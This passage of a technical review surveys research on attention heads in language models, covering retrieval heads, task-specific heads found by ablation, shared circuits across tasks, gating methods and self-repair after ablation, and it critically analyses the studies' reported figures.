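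Masking retrieval heads also lowered Mistral-7B's score on questions about recent news articles by up to 23.1%. It made answers to reasoning problems worse too, mainly when the model wrote out its steps, probably because the model then has to look back at the question and its earlier steps.

#### The active heads change with each token

An average score can hide changes in which heads are active during a single answer. *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied the same copying criterion to each generated token separately. The table gives the overlap between consecutive tokens as the number of heads active at both divided by the number active at either.

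| Model | Average number active per token | Active at least once | Overlap between consecutive tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 9.7 | 149 of 672 | 0.32 |
| Phi-4-mini | 6.1 | 176 of 768 | 0.51 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.0 | 238 of 1,024 | 0.28 |
| Qwen3 8B | 20.2 | 415 of 1,152 | 0.37 |
| Llama 2 13B | 6.2 | 172 of 1,600 | 0.50 |

Lin and colleagues conclude that a fixed list misses many of the heads that matter at a given moment. They compared the active heads with each model's 20 best heads on average and found an overlap, calculated in the same way, of between 0.18 and 0.46. These values are low partly because the two sets differ in size. Llama 3.1 8B has about 13 active heads per token, so the overlap would be at most about 0.65 even if all of them were on the list. The reported value of 0.35 implies that roughly two-thirds of the active heads were on the list. Similar calculations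 for the other four models give about 63 to 73%.

Lin and colleagues also extended the list for Llama 3.1 8B to 100 heads, and the overlap fell to 0.12. With 13 active heads, the highest possible overlap is 0.13, so nearly all the active heads must have been on the list. The lower overlap therefore doesn't support their conclusion that the active heads lie outside any fixed list, though they take it as further evidence. A fixed list of about a tenth of the model's heads would cover almost all the copying in this test, although only a few of those heads are active at a time.

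More narrowly, the ablations suggest that someone trying to switch retrieval off by masking a short fixed list of heads would miss some of the active ones. At each token, Lin and colleagues ran the model once to find the active heads, masked them, and ran it again. This damaged retrieval in Llama 3.1 8B far more than masking a similar number of heads from the fixed list or at random. Other heads then became active, including about five to seven of the top 20, but accuracy still fell from 100% to zero by the time 20 heads were masked. The method selects the heads attending to the right word at that moment, so one would expect it to do more damage than any list made in advance.

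#### Heads that carry an answer into another language

In *Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models*, Patel, Trivedi and colleagues (2026) put the needle in one language and asked for the answer in another. A head gets credit if, for example, it attends to the English word "park" while the model produces the German word. They call the high-scoring heads retrieval-transition heads. In Qwen2.5 7B, at most six of the top 15 retrieval-transition heads are also among the top 15 ordinary retrieval heads for the same language, but about half of the top 50 are shared.

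The researchers masked 25 heads of each type and tested the models on school mathematics problems in four languages, with the question and answer in the same language.

| Model | No masking | Random heads | Retrieval heads | Retrieval-transition heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 24.7% | 23.3% | 19.7% | 7.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.7% | 52.0% | 38.9% | 6.7% |

Accuracy fell sharply even in English, from 73.2% to 3.6% for Llama 3.1 8B. Patel and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the heads connect the model's internal reasoning to the language of its output. But the transition heads may be needed to write fluent text in general, not only to carry retrieved information into a language. On German exam questions that Qwen2.5 7B got wrong under both kinds of masking, 64% of its answers were incoherent or repetitive when the transition heads were masked, compared with 13% when the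 ordinary retrieval heads were masked.

This study also shows how much the threshold affects the number of retrieval heads found. Patel and colleagues count every head that scores at least 0.01, a cut-off they attribute to the original study, which states 0.1. Across five languages, 18 to 26% of the heads in their three models qualify, compared with 3 to 6% in the original study. Testing more languages explains part of the increase, but comparing only the percentages could wrongly suggest that newer models have several times as many retrieval heads.

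#### Heads that use a passage without copying it

The scores for retrieval and retrieval-transition heads both require a head to attend to a token that matches the output, either exactly or in translation. But a model often needs information from tokens that don't match its output. Suppose a long text mentions that Yuki lives next to the Eiffel Tower, and the question is which character lives in France. A head could attend to "Eiffel Tower" and write "Yuki" into the residual stream. This would not raise either score, because the model outputs "Yuki" rather than "Eiffel Tower".

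Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, score what a head writes. Their method, called LOCOS, first calculates how much each position $j$ contributes, through the head, to the logit of the right token $y$:

$$\phi_j = A_{ij}\; u_y^{\top} W_O W_V\, x_j$$

where $u_y$ is the row of the unembedding matrix for $y$. In their illustration, one head puts an attention weight of 0.30 on "Eiffel Tower" but contributes almost nothing to "Yuki", while another puts only 0.08 there and contributes 1.3. An attention score prefers the first head and LOCOS the second.

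A head might also raise the right answer for reasons unrelated to the passage. The method therefore subtracts what the rest of the text contributes, scaled to the length of the needle:

$$S = \sum_{j \in \text{needle}} \phi_j \;-\; \frac{n}{N-n} \sum_{j \notin \text{needle}} \phi_j$$

where $n$ is the number of tokens in the needle and $N$ the number in the whole text. If a needle of 20 tokens stands in a text of 2,020, the contribution of the other 2,000 tokens counts for one hundredth.

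Gema and colleagues tested six Qwen3, Gemma 3 and OLMo 3.1 models with 8 to 32 billion parameters on NoLiMa, a benchmark of questions that require this kind of inference. They disabled heads by replacing their queries with average ones. This method can disable a single head even in models with grouped-query attention, whereas Venkatesh's method could not disable a head in Qwen2.5 without also disabling its neighbours. The table shows how disabling 50 of Qwen3 8B's 1,152 heads affected its answers, scored by their word overlap with the right answer.

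| Heads removed | Word overlap |
|---|---|
| None | 0.401 |
| Random | close to 0.4 |
| Top heads by the original retrieval score | 0.292 |
| Top heads by attention alone, needle against the rest | 0.148 |
| Top heads by LOCOS | 0.000 |

The fourth row is the most informative control because it separates the two changes to the method. It uses the same comparison between the needle and the rest of the text but ignores what the heads write. In Qwen3 8B, changing the comparison accounts for about half of the improvement over the original score. Measuring what the heads write had a larger effect in Qwen3 32B, where removing the LOCOS heads reduced the overlap to 0.077 and removing the attention-only heads reduced it to 0.346. The two methods were about equal in Qwen3 14B and OLMo 3.1 32B. LOCOS is more reliable across models, but in Gemma 3 27B the attention-only method found more important heads.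 Removing 20 heads there left an overlap of 0.369 with LOCOS and 0.118 with attention alone.

Gema and colleagues tested whether the result is circular, since LOCOS selects heads that favor the right answer and removing them naturally makes that answer less likely. They removed the heads with the most negative scores, whose contributions to the right answer are also large but come mainly from outside the needle. This had little more effect than removing random heads. Removing the LOCOS heads also left recall of stored facts and simple arithmetic close to normal, so the damage is not general.

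Removing the LOCOS heads also harmed literal copying in five of the six models, though less severely, so they are not a separate group that handles only inference. On questions that combine facts from several paragraphs, removing the heads chosen by the original retrieval score did more damage than removing the LOCOS heads in both Gemma models and in OLMo. The best score for finding important heads therefore depends on both the task and the model.

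A head's LOCOS rank is a poor predictor of its individual effect, even where removing the whole group destroys the ability. When Gema and colleagues measured the effect of single heads by activation patching, only two of the ten most important heads in Qwen3 8B, and three of the ten in Gemma 3 12B, were also in the LOCOS top ten. They therefore treat the LOCOS heads as causal as a group rather than individually. LOCOS also measures only direct contributions to the logits, so a head that works by influencing later heads, as L24 H18 does in Chinchilla, could have a large effect and still rank low.

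## Removing a task's heads and testing other tasks

Switching off an ability is useful to an auditor only if the rest of the model keeps working. Most of the studies so far measured the damage from removing heads on only one task or a few. Two studies from 2026 tested other tasks systematically and reached nearly opposite conclusions. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, Bair, Xu and colleagues removed five heads at a time and found that models lost much of their ability in mathematics or programming, while their scores on general benchmarks barely changed. Li and Subramani found that ablating a task's own circuit damages that task about as much as ablating another task's circuit.

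### Finding five heads among a thousand

Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 heads. The direct way to find the five that matter most for a task is to remove each head in turn, test the model on a whole set of questions each time, and leave out the head whose removal does the most damage, then repeat this four more times with the remaining heads. This takes about 5,100 tests. Choosing the five heads whose removal does the most damage in the first round takes only 1,024.

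Bair and colleagues use a method from compressed sensing, a technique for reconstructing a signal that is mostly zeros from a few measurements:

1. They draw random subsets of heads, typically 1 to 5% of the model each, balanced so that every head appears in about the same number of subsets.
2. For each subset, they set the outputs of all its heads to zero and measure the model's accuracy on a sample of questions (100 for mathematics and code).
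3. They fit a regression that predicts accuracy from which heads were missing.
4. They return the five heads with the most negative coefficients.

The regression chooses the coefficients $x_j$ that minimise

$$\frac{1}{2M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\Big(y_i-\beta_0-\sum_j \Phi_{ij}\,x_j\Big)^2+\lambda\sum_j |x_j|$$

where $M$ is the number of tests, $y_i$ the accuracy in test $i$, $\beta_0$ the accuracy with nothing removed, and $\Phi_{ij}$ is 1 if test $i$ removed head $j$ and 0 otherwise. The last term penalises every non-zero coefficient, so most of them end up at zero.

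Suppose a model has six heads, A to F, and scores 80%. Removing A and C gives 50%, removing B and D gives 80%, and removing C and E gives 50%. It could be that removing either A or E lowers the score by 30 points, but the penalty favours the simpler explanation that only removing C does. This identifies C in three tests, instead of the six needed to remove each head separately.

In theory, the number of tests needed grows with $k \log(N/k)$ for $k$ important heads out of $N$. By that formula, searching for five heads in a model with five times as many heads takes only about 30% more tests. For mathematics in Llama 3.1 8B, Bair and colleagues ran 100 tests that each removed about 20 heads, so each head was removed in only about two tests. Removing the five heads they found lowered the model's score by 48.4 points, compared with 55.4 points for the heads found with 5,120 tests.

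The count of 100 tests excludes tuning. Bair and colleagues recommend trying 100, 200 and 300 tests at three removal rates each. Running all nine combinations takes 1,800 tests per task, more than removing every head once would take. The method therefore saves tests only if the same settings work for many tasks, or if the model is much larger than these models.

The method also assumes that the effects of removing several heads roughly add up. If two heads can each do the same job, removing just one has little effect and neither gets a large coefficient, so the search is best at finding heads without backups.

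### Five heads for mathematics and five for code

The researchers tested instruction-tuned Llama and Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and MBPP, a set of short Python exercises. The table shows what each model lost without the five heads found for a given task, averaged over three runs of the search. The shares are calculated from the other columns.

| Model | GSM8K before | Points lost | Share lost | MBPP before | Points lost | Share lost |
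|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 32.9% | 22.8 | 69% | 32.2% | 6.9 | 21% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 65.7% | 40.8 | 62% | 46.2% | 10.4 | 23% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.5% | 40.6 | 52% | 58.4% | 11.7 | 20% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 63.5% | 31.7 | 50% | 53.6% | 49.0 | 91% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 82.6% | 60.5 | 73% | 37.6% | 34.9 | 93% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 45.8% | 23.3 | 51% | 36.0% | 36.0 | 100% |

Removing the mathematics heads lowered the average score on four general benchmarks by at most 1.3 points, and removing the code heads lowered it by at most 3.7. Removing five random heads from Llama 3.1 8B lowered its score by 6.0 points on GSM8K and 1.2 on MBPP.

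Most of the damage to mathematics in Llama 3.1 8B comes from removing two heads, L16 H21 and L15 H13. Removing only these two lowered GSM8K accuracy by 35 points. Their jobs are also identifiable. According to an earlier analysis by Nikankin and colleagues, L16 H21 tends to attend to the first number in a sum and L15 H13 to the second. Bair and colleagues compared four versions of the search, and these were the only two heads that all four returned for GSM8K. L24 H31 was the only one that all four returned for code. The other heads on each list of five are much less certain, and the researchers say that the number of task-specific heads is usually below five.

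When Bair and colleagues kept the task's own heads and removed most of the others, the model performed poorly. They describe the task's heads as necessary but not as a self-contained circuit.

The evidence that heads are specific to their task is stronger for mathematics than for code. GSM8K and MBPP require the model to write out a solution, whereas all four general benchmarks are multiple-choice, so removing heads that help with any long answer would lower the GSM8K and MBPP scores without affecting the general benchmarks. A second mathematics dataset consists of short sums, for which the model only has to assign a high probability to the right answer. Removing the GSM8K heads from Llama 3.1 8B lowered accuracy on these sums by 60.2 points, which is evidence that the heads don't just help with long answers. The second code dataset also requires the model to write programs, so it can't provide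 similar evidence. The most useful comparison would be to test the mathematics heads on code and the code heads on mathematics, but the study's detailed tables don't give these results.

Averaging also hides some of the damage. Removing Qwen2.5 7B's code heads lowered its HellaSwag score from 80.4% to 71.3%, but its average over the four benchmarks fell by only 3.7 points.

The effects were even more concentrated for swearing. The researchers gave the models prompts such as a request for words to filter from a website, and counted the swear words in the answers. Removing the top-ranked head in Llama 3.1 8B cut the count by 82%. But the count would also fall if the model declined to answer or replaced letters with asterisks, so this head may not be where the model stores or retrieves swear words.

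*Cognitive Mirrors* (2025) also reports that few heads matter for each of eight reasoning functions, in Llama, Qwen and Yi models of about 3 to 9 billion parameters.

### Heads that many tasks need

The search identified some heads for several tasks. Bair and colleagues call these universal heads and excluded them from the lists before measuring specificity. Universal heads appeared in all three Llama models and two of the Qwen models, always in the first two layers. Removing L1 H29 alone from Llama 3.1 8B reduced its mathematics and code scores to almost zero and lowered its general benchmark scores by 37.9 points. On GSM8K the model often repeated one sentence of its reasoning, and on MBPP it answered every exercise with a function that tests for prime numbers.

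Leaving these heads out makes sense in a search for task-specific ones, but the small effect on other benchmarks is then partly a result of selection. The filter may also have missed some. Of the five mathematics heads listed for Qwen2.5 7B, three are in layer 0 and one is in layer 1, and L0 H25 is also listed for rhyming. The largest GSM8K loss in the table, 60.5 points, therefore comes from a model whose listed mathematics heads are mostly in the layers where universal heads occur.

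The factual recall bottleneck that Venkatesh found in layer 0 of Qwen2.5 7B probably serves many tasks, not factual recall in particular. Venkatesh's top recall head, L0 H0, shares its keys and values with the universal head, L0 H3, so Venkatesh's method disabled both. When Bair and colleagues removed only L0 H3, the model lost 40.5 points on mathematics and 43.5 on code.

A head can also look specific to a subject when it is specific to a question format. Bair and colleagues removed L0 H14 from Llama 3.2 3B and tested the model on WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. All three scores fell to about the level of guessing. The score on MMLU, which uses the same question format for ordinary subjects, also fell, from 60.4% to 23.7%, while GSM8K fell by 1.3 points and MBPP by 0.8. Without the MMLU result, these scores could suggest that the head gives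 access to dangerous knowledge.

Llama 3.1 8B had no such head. Removing the top five heads for each WMDP subject lowered its score by at most 3.2 points, so the study doesn't show a way to remove hazardous knowledge from that model by switching off a few heads.

### Whether larger models are more localized

Bair and colleagues conclude that capabilities are more localized in larger models, because removing five heads lowers their scores more. The table supports this only in part. In the Llama models, the loss on GSM8K rises from 22.8 points at 1 billion parameters to about 41 at 3 and 8 billion. But the smallest model starts at 32.9%, so it could not have lost 41 points. As a share of the original score, the loss falls with size, from 69% to 52%. In the Qwen models, the loss is largest at 7 billion parameters by either measure.

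Five heads are also a smaller share of the larger model, 0.5% of the heads in Llama 3.1 8B compared with 1% in Llama 3.2 1B. Losing half of an ability after removing 0.5% of the heads could count as more localized than losing two-thirds after removing 1%, so the comparison depends on the measure. Rivière and Trott found that single heads mattered far less at 410 million parameters than at 14 million.

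There is better evidence that the heads' roles become broader or narrower as models grow. In the 3B and 8B Llama models, removing the heads found with GSM8K also badly damaged performance on short sums. In the 1B model, removing them lowered the score by 22.8 points on GSM8K but only 2.0 on the sums, so they seem to serve something other than arithmetic. The heads tied to the multiple-choice format appeared in the 1B and 3B models but not in the 8B model. Both observations suggest that heads in larger models fit the researchers' categories better, though they come from only three models in one family.

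### Circuits that recur across inputs and tasks

Li and Subramani studied five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families. Their six tasks were two-digit addition, Boolean logic, indirect object identification (IOI), questions about the colours of objects, and the easy and hard parts of ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they scored every attention head and MLP block and kept the top 10%. The task's circuit, $S$, consists of the components kept for at least half of the prompts.

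Reuse measures how much of each prompt's own list $C_i$ belongs to the task's circuit:

$$\text{Reuse}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|S\cap C_i|}{|C_i|}$$

If 21 of the 24 components in a prompt's list are in the circuit, that prompt's reuse is 87.5%. Median reuse was 88.6% with edge attribution patching (EAP-IG) and 78.4% with relevance patching, which replaces the gradient with a different backward signal. A task therefore relies on much the same components from one prompt to the next.

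Li and Subramani then applied their specificity test to these circuits. With $\Delta_A^B$ for the accuracy that task $A$ loses when they ablate task $B$'s circuit, the specificity gap is

$$\Delta_A^A-\frac{1}{5}\sum_{B\neq A}\Delta_A^B$$

If addition lost 70 points when its own circuit was removed and an average of 20 when each of the other five was removed in turn, its gap would be 50. Across all tasks and models, the measured gap averaged 0.7 points with EAP-IG and 5.4 with relevance patching. Using mean ablation instead of zero ablation raised these averages only to 1.6 and 6.9.

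The higher figure for relevance patching comes entirely from the two Gemma models, whose gaps were about 13 points. The gaps in the other three models were between −1.0 and 1.1 points. Relevance patching also found circuits that mattered less. Ablating them reduced accuracy by only 11% of its original value beyond the reduction from ablating random sets of components, compared with 56% for EAP-IG.

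Changing between the two methods also altered the circuit more than changing the task did. The two methods' circuits for the same task had an average overlap (components in both divided by components in either) of 0.23, while EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56.

In Llama 3.2 3B, all six EAP-IG circuits shared 14 MLP blocks and three heads. One head, L4 H10, sends most of its attention to the beginning-of-text token. Another, L15 H18, attends to whatever the task is about, such as the digits in addition and the names in IOI. None of the three is on Bair and colleagues' list of universal heads for the instruction-tuned version of the same model, so a head can evidently appear in every circuit without being indispensable to every task.

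### How far the two studies conflict

The studies differ in almost every part of their design.

| | Bair and colleagues | Li and Subramani |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 1 to 14 billion parameters | 2 to 4 billion parameters |
| Components removed | 5 heads | roughly 22 to 105 heads and MLP blocks |
| Selection | damage when random groups are missing | estimates from gradients |
| Components that serve many tasks | left out | kept |
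| Tasks | mathematics, code, rhyming, swearing | addition, logic, IOI, multiple-choice questions |
| Comparison | one set of heads on several tasks | several circuits on one task |

The most important difference is the MLP blocks. In Gemma 2 2B, the list for a typical prompt contains 20 to 24 of the model's 26 MLP blocks and at most four heads. For addition in Llama 3.2 3B, the list contains all 28 MLP blocks and 42 heads. A model that has lost nearly all its MLP blocks can do very little, whichever heads are also removed. Removing either of two such circuits will do similar damage to any task, so the near-zero gaps in the Gemma models with EAP-IG are almost no evidence about heads.

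The MLP blocks also weaken the evidence that the circuits are necessary. The random sets used for comparison should contain as many MLP blocks as the circuit, all from outside it. When a circuit contains 20 of the 26 blocks, only six are left for the random set. The comparison then can't be fair, and it probably makes the circuits look more necessary than they are.

Some of the conflict remains despite this objection. Li and Subramani also split each pair of circuits into the components that both tasks use and those that only one uses, and most of the MLP blocks are in the shared part. Ablating the components that only one task uses usually hurt other tasks about as much as that task, or more. If every task had a few heads of its own, we would expect this ablation to hurt that task more than the others.

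Addition was the exception. Ablating the components found only in its circuit removed 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks. The smallest addition circuits, with 1% of the components, were also specific to addition in most models. Bair and colleagues' best evidence also comes from arithmetic, so the studies agree that arithmetic is unusually separable from other tasks. But the smallest addition circuits consist mostly of MLP blocks, so the studies don't agree that heads are responsible.

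Bair and colleagues also test whether removing the mathematics heads harms other tasks, whereas Li and Subramani test whether removing other tasks' circuits harms a given task. A fragile task could pass the first test and fail the second. If removing any of many different sets of heads breaks GSM8K, removing the mathematics heads may leave other tasks intact even though removing another task's heads would harm GSM8K just as much. The test with random heads partly rules this out for mathematics in Llama 3.1 8B, but ruling it out fully would require removing heads chosen for other tasks.

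Llama 3.2 3B Instruct appears in both studies, so it would be the natural model for an experiment to decide between them. Researchers would find the top heads for every task in both studies, once by random removals and once by gradients, without filtering out universal heads. They would then remove 5, 10, 20 and 50 heads at a time from each set, leaving the MLP blocks running, and measure the effect on every task, including tasks that require long answers. As a control, they would remove random heads from the same layers.

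If the gap is large for five heads and shrinks as more are removed, both studies' results hold for the sets of heads they removed. If the gap is large only for arithmetic, Bair and colleagues generalised too far. If the two search methods give different gaps for the same number of heads, the choice of method explains the conflict. Repeating the experiment on models with 8 and 70 billion parameters would then test the claim about model size.

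### Different sets of heads that suffice

Both studies look for one list of heads per task. In *Causal Head Gating*, Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025) tested whether such a list is unique. They multiplied each head's output by a gate between 0 and 1, kept the model's weights fixed, and trained the gates to make the correct text as likely as possible. They then continued the training twice, once with slight pressure to raise the gates and once with pressure to lower them, and assigned each head a role based on how its gate responded.

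| Role | Gate when pushed up | Gate when pushed down |
|---|---|---|
| Facilitating | high | high |
| Interfering | low | low |
| Irrelevant | high | low |

This requires one extra number per head and takes minutes, even for models with billions of parameters. Unlike activation patching, it needs no matched pairs of prompts. Nam and colleagues trained the gates ten times per task on each of four Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. For the smallest and largest models, the table gives the share of heads that counted as facilitating in all ten runs and the share that did in at least one.

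| Task | 1B, all runs | 1B, any run | 8B, all runs | 8B, any run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax | 1.2% | 72.1% | 1.4% | 68.5% |
| Common sense | 3.9% | 56.6% | 18.7% | 60.3% |
| Mathematics | 38.3% | 81.1% | 25.3% | 75.0% |

On syntax, about 14 heads in the 8B model helped in every run, while about 700 helped in at least one. Nam and colleagues conclude that the model contains several sets of heads, with little overlap, that can each do the task, and that a head's role depends on which other heads are active. Training the gates may create some of this variety. A set of heads may also work when the others are turned down even if the intact model does not rely on it.

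Nam and colleagues found about 260 heads in Llama 3.1 8B that helped with mathematics in every run, while Bair and colleagues eliminated much of the same model's mathematical ability by removing only two. These results are compatible because a task can depend heavily on two heads and still use hundreds of others. Nam and colleagues counted heads that contributed only a little, and they scored the model on whole written solutions, including the English and the notation. The overall distribution of roles was very similar in models from 1 to 8 billion parameters, which does not support the idea that larger models are more localized.

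Nam and colleagues also trained gates to destroy one ability and preserve another in Llama 3.2 3B Instruct. The model performed simple word tasks, either from ten examples or from an instruction, and the gates were trained on five tasks and tested on a sixth. When the gates were supposed to preserve learning from examples, accuracy on forming plurals fell from 98% to 92% with examples and from 98% to zero with an instruction. When they were supposed to preserve instruction following, accuracy with examples fell to zero, but accuracy with an instruction also fell, to 21%. Gates trained explicitly to separate two abilities can therefore do so fairly cleanly, but not for every task or in both directions.

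In *K-MSHC*, Chowdhary, Chin and Chakrabarty (2025) define a circuit in a way that treats its heads as interchangeable. They looked for the smallest set of heads in Gemma-9B of which any ten restore part of the model's ability to tell right examples from wrong ones. They ran the search 20 times each for grammar, arithmetic equations and word problems. They call the heads that appeared in almost every run for a task that task's "super-heads".

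In the paper's results, super-heads hardly overlap between tasks, although its introduction describes them as shared. Weaker heads overlap more. Among heads selected in at least half the runs, grammar and arithmetic shared about 20%. Among those selected in at least 75% of runs, arithmetic and word problems shared the most, at about 10%.

These heads are not comparable to the two mathematics heads in Llama 3.1 8B, because if any ten heads from a larger set are enough, the task does not depend on any single one. Chowdhary and colleagues also measured whether a simple classifier could recover the answer from the model's final layer, not whether the model gave that answer. They did not test whether removing one task's super-heads leaves the other tasks unaffected.

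### Harmful heads and inactive heads

Removing a head can also improve a model's performance on a task. Nguyen, Bair and Kolter (2026), in *Can Capability Enhancement Be Localized?*, tested three models with 3 billion parameters each on four tasks. They removed each head one at a time, picked the ten whose removal helped most, and tried removing every pair and trio of these. They then tested the models on new questions with the best set removed. All twelve combinations of model and task improved, most by 1 to 3 points. The largest gain was in arithmetic, where SmolLM3 rose from 70.4% to 83.5%.

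A well-trained model would seem to have no reason to keep such heads. Nguyen and colleagues show with a small theoretical model that conflict between tasks can produce them. Two equally common tasks both include a random input $U$, which is 1 or −1. The first task should ignore $U$, and the second should multiply it by $a$. The model has to use one multiplier, $u$, for both, so the average squared error due to $U$ is

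$$\frac{1}{2}\big(u^2+(a-u)^2\big)$$

This is smallest when $u=a/2$, which leaves an error of $a^2/4$ on each task. Nguyen and colleagues prove that, in their model, ordinary training concentrates the response to $U$ in one head. Removing that head sets $u$ to zero, which eliminates the error on the first task and raises the error on the second to $a^2$.

In this account, a head that harms one task is useful for another. Nguyen and colleagues do not claim that this explains the gains in the three language models. One could test it by checking whether removing the same heads in those models worsens performance on other tasks. In Nam and colleagues' four models, at most 1.3% of heads interfered with a task in all ten runs, which also suggests that harm depends on the task and on the other heads.

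Other heads do nearly nothing on a given input. *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* (Sandoval-Segura, Wang et al., 2025) compared twelve ways of detecting them in 14 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Earlier work looked for heads that attend mostly to the first token, which often carries little information. The best method for most models instead measured the average size of a head's output relative to the other heads in its layer. On average, the researchers could set more than 12% of heads to zero while keeping MMLU accuracy within one percentage point of the original. Looking only at attention to the first token would have missed more than 7% of the inactive heads on average.

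Sandoval-Segura and colleagues chose the heads anew for each input, so the result does not mean that a model could permanently lose 12% of its heads. They cite an earlier finding that a head in Llama-2-7B can be dormant on Wikipedia text and active on computer code. If removing a head has no effect on one benchmark, the head may be inactive on those questions but still important for others.

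## How the rest of the model compensates for a removed head

In most tests of whether a head matters, researchers remove it and measure the damage. This can make a working head look unimportant if later parts of the model change their output in response, as GPT-2 small's backup heads did when researchers removed the Name Movers. Similar compensation may also explain why the two components with the largest direct effects in Chinchilla 70B had much smaller total effects. An auditor who switches off a head may therefore find that the behaviour continues.

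### Three ways to make up a loss

Suppose a head adds 0.50 to the logit of the correct token. The table uses invented numbers to show what might happen when a researcher removes the head's output.

| Source | Contribution before | Contribution after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed head | 0.50 | 0 | −0.50 |
| A later head | 0.10 | 0.25 | +0.15 |
| A later MLP block | −0.20 | −0.10 | +0.10 |
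| Rescaling of the final vector | 0 | 0.05 | +0.05 |
| Sum | 0.40 | 0.20 | −0.20 |

The head's direct effect is 0.50, but removing it costs only 0.20 in total. The remaining 0.30 is self-repair, which Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define as

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

where $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the ablated head's own direct effect. Here that gives −0.20 − (−0.50) = 0.30.

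The three compensating changes have different causes. The later head takes over part of the removed head's job. The MLP block had been cancelling part of the removed head's output, which researchers call erasure, and it cancels less once the head is removed. The last change comes from the normalisation step before the unembedding, which divides the final vector by its size. Removing a head usually makes that vector smaller, so the division amplifies whatever remains.

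### Whole attention layers in a 7-billion-parameter model

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) measured compensation in a 32-layer Chinchilla model with 7 billion parameters. They used 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. At the last token of each prompt, they replaced the output of one whole attention layer with its output on other prompts, then measured how the direct effects of all later layers changed.

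In their examples, removing one attention layer made a later one, layer 20, contribute substantially more to the logit of the model's chosen token, while the other attention layers barely changed. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that regrew its heads. Many later MLP blocks had been lowering that logit, and they lowered it less after the removal. When the removed layer was in the middle of the model, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. The balance between them shifted with depth, and when the researchers removed layer 23, almost all the compensation came from MLP blocks.

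Wang and colleagues guessed that dropout gave GPT-2 small its backup heads. The Chinchilla model also compensates for removed components but was trained without dropout, so dropout can't be a necessary cause. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that ordinary training may occasionally break parts of a network and so favour networks that are robust to such damage.

These results come from ablating whole layers, which removes all of a layer's heads at once and disturbs the model much more than removing a single head. The study also does not identify which heads in layer 20 responded.

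### Single heads on ordinary text

Rushing and Nanda removed heads one at a time in Pythia models, GPT-2 models and Llama-7B. They ran each model on up to a million tokens of general text from the Pile, the dataset used to train Pythia, and focused on the 2% of tokens where each head's direct effect was largest. In every model, removing many of the later-layer heads led the rest of the model to compensate, which is called self-repair, but on average this did not fully restore the lost effect.

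The amount the models restored varied too much for the researchers to give a single figure. For the same head in Pythia-410m, later components replaced almost none of the head's contribution on some tokens and more than all of it on others, and in those cases removing the head improved the prediction. One head, L20 H14, had large direct effects that were not clearly related to how much removing it hurt the prediction.

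Rushing and Nanda think this compensation rarely ruins the search for a circuit. A few components usually matter far more than the rest, so they still stand out even when ablation understates their effect. Heads near the cut-off are more likely to be wrongly included or excluded.

#### Normalisation and erasing neurons

Normalisation can repair a loss even when no later component responds. For a head with nothing after it except the final normalisation,

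$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'}-1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

where $S$ and $S'$ are the normalising factors before and after the ablation. If $S/S'$ is 1.02, the first term widens a gap of 10 logits between two tokens by 0.2. For one head in Pythia-160m, the ratio was above 1 on 91% of the selected tokens with resampling ablation and on all of them with zero ablation. The method of ablation therefore affects how much self-repair a researcher sees.

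Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation offset about 30% of a head's direct effect across models. They treat this figure as rough because they had to limit each token's share to between 0 and 100% to get a usable average.

They also traced part of the compensation to individual MLP neurons. When they ablated L30 H8 in Llama-7B, the most responsive of the 11,008 neurons in the last MLP block often offset at least 10% of the head's effect. In the smaller models, most of the strongest responders were neurons that had been erasing some of the head's effect before the ablation. The neurons involved changed with the prompt. For one head in Pythia-160m, no neuron was among the ten strongest responders on more than 16% of the tokens with the most self-repair.

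#### Iterative inference

Rushing and Nanda tentatively explain the rest as iterative inference, in which each layer improves the model's current guess. Several heads may be able to move a name, with the first to do so also signaling that the name has been moved. If that head is removed, the signal is missing, so a later head moves the name. As evidence, they note that GPT-2 small's backup heads sometimes move names on ordinary text even without ablation. A head in GPT-2 medium also contributed less when they added its own output to its input. However, they informally observed no sign of self-repair for Previous Token and Induction heads.

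### Compensation as a response to the dose

In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that apparent self-repair is a fixed response to the size of the intervention. A single ablation can't show whether a later component switches on when an earlier one fails or always responds in proportion to it. Telling these apart requires interventions of several sizes.

The researchers asked four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters to judge statements as true or false. Each statement had a partner with the opposite answer that differed in only one detail. In each model, one or two MLP neurons accounted for 53 to 57% of the total effect on the verdict. If such a neuron has activation $a$ on a statement and $a'$ on its partner, setting it to a value $v$ gives the dose

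$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m-v)}{a'-a}, \qquad m = \frac{a+a'}{2}$$

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron's value unchanged, 0 sets it halfway between its values for the two statements, and −1 gives it the partner's value.

Suppose the neuron's activation is 3 on the true statement and 1 on the false one. Setting it to zero gives a dose of −2 on the true statement, which is more than a full swap. On the false statement, it gives a dose of +2, which strengthens the original signal instead of removing it. Zero ablation can therefore have opposite effects on two prompts, and the experimenter doesn't control which effect each prompt gets.

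Ahmad and colleagues then measured how much each later component contributed to the verdict at different doses, and fitted a line:

$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

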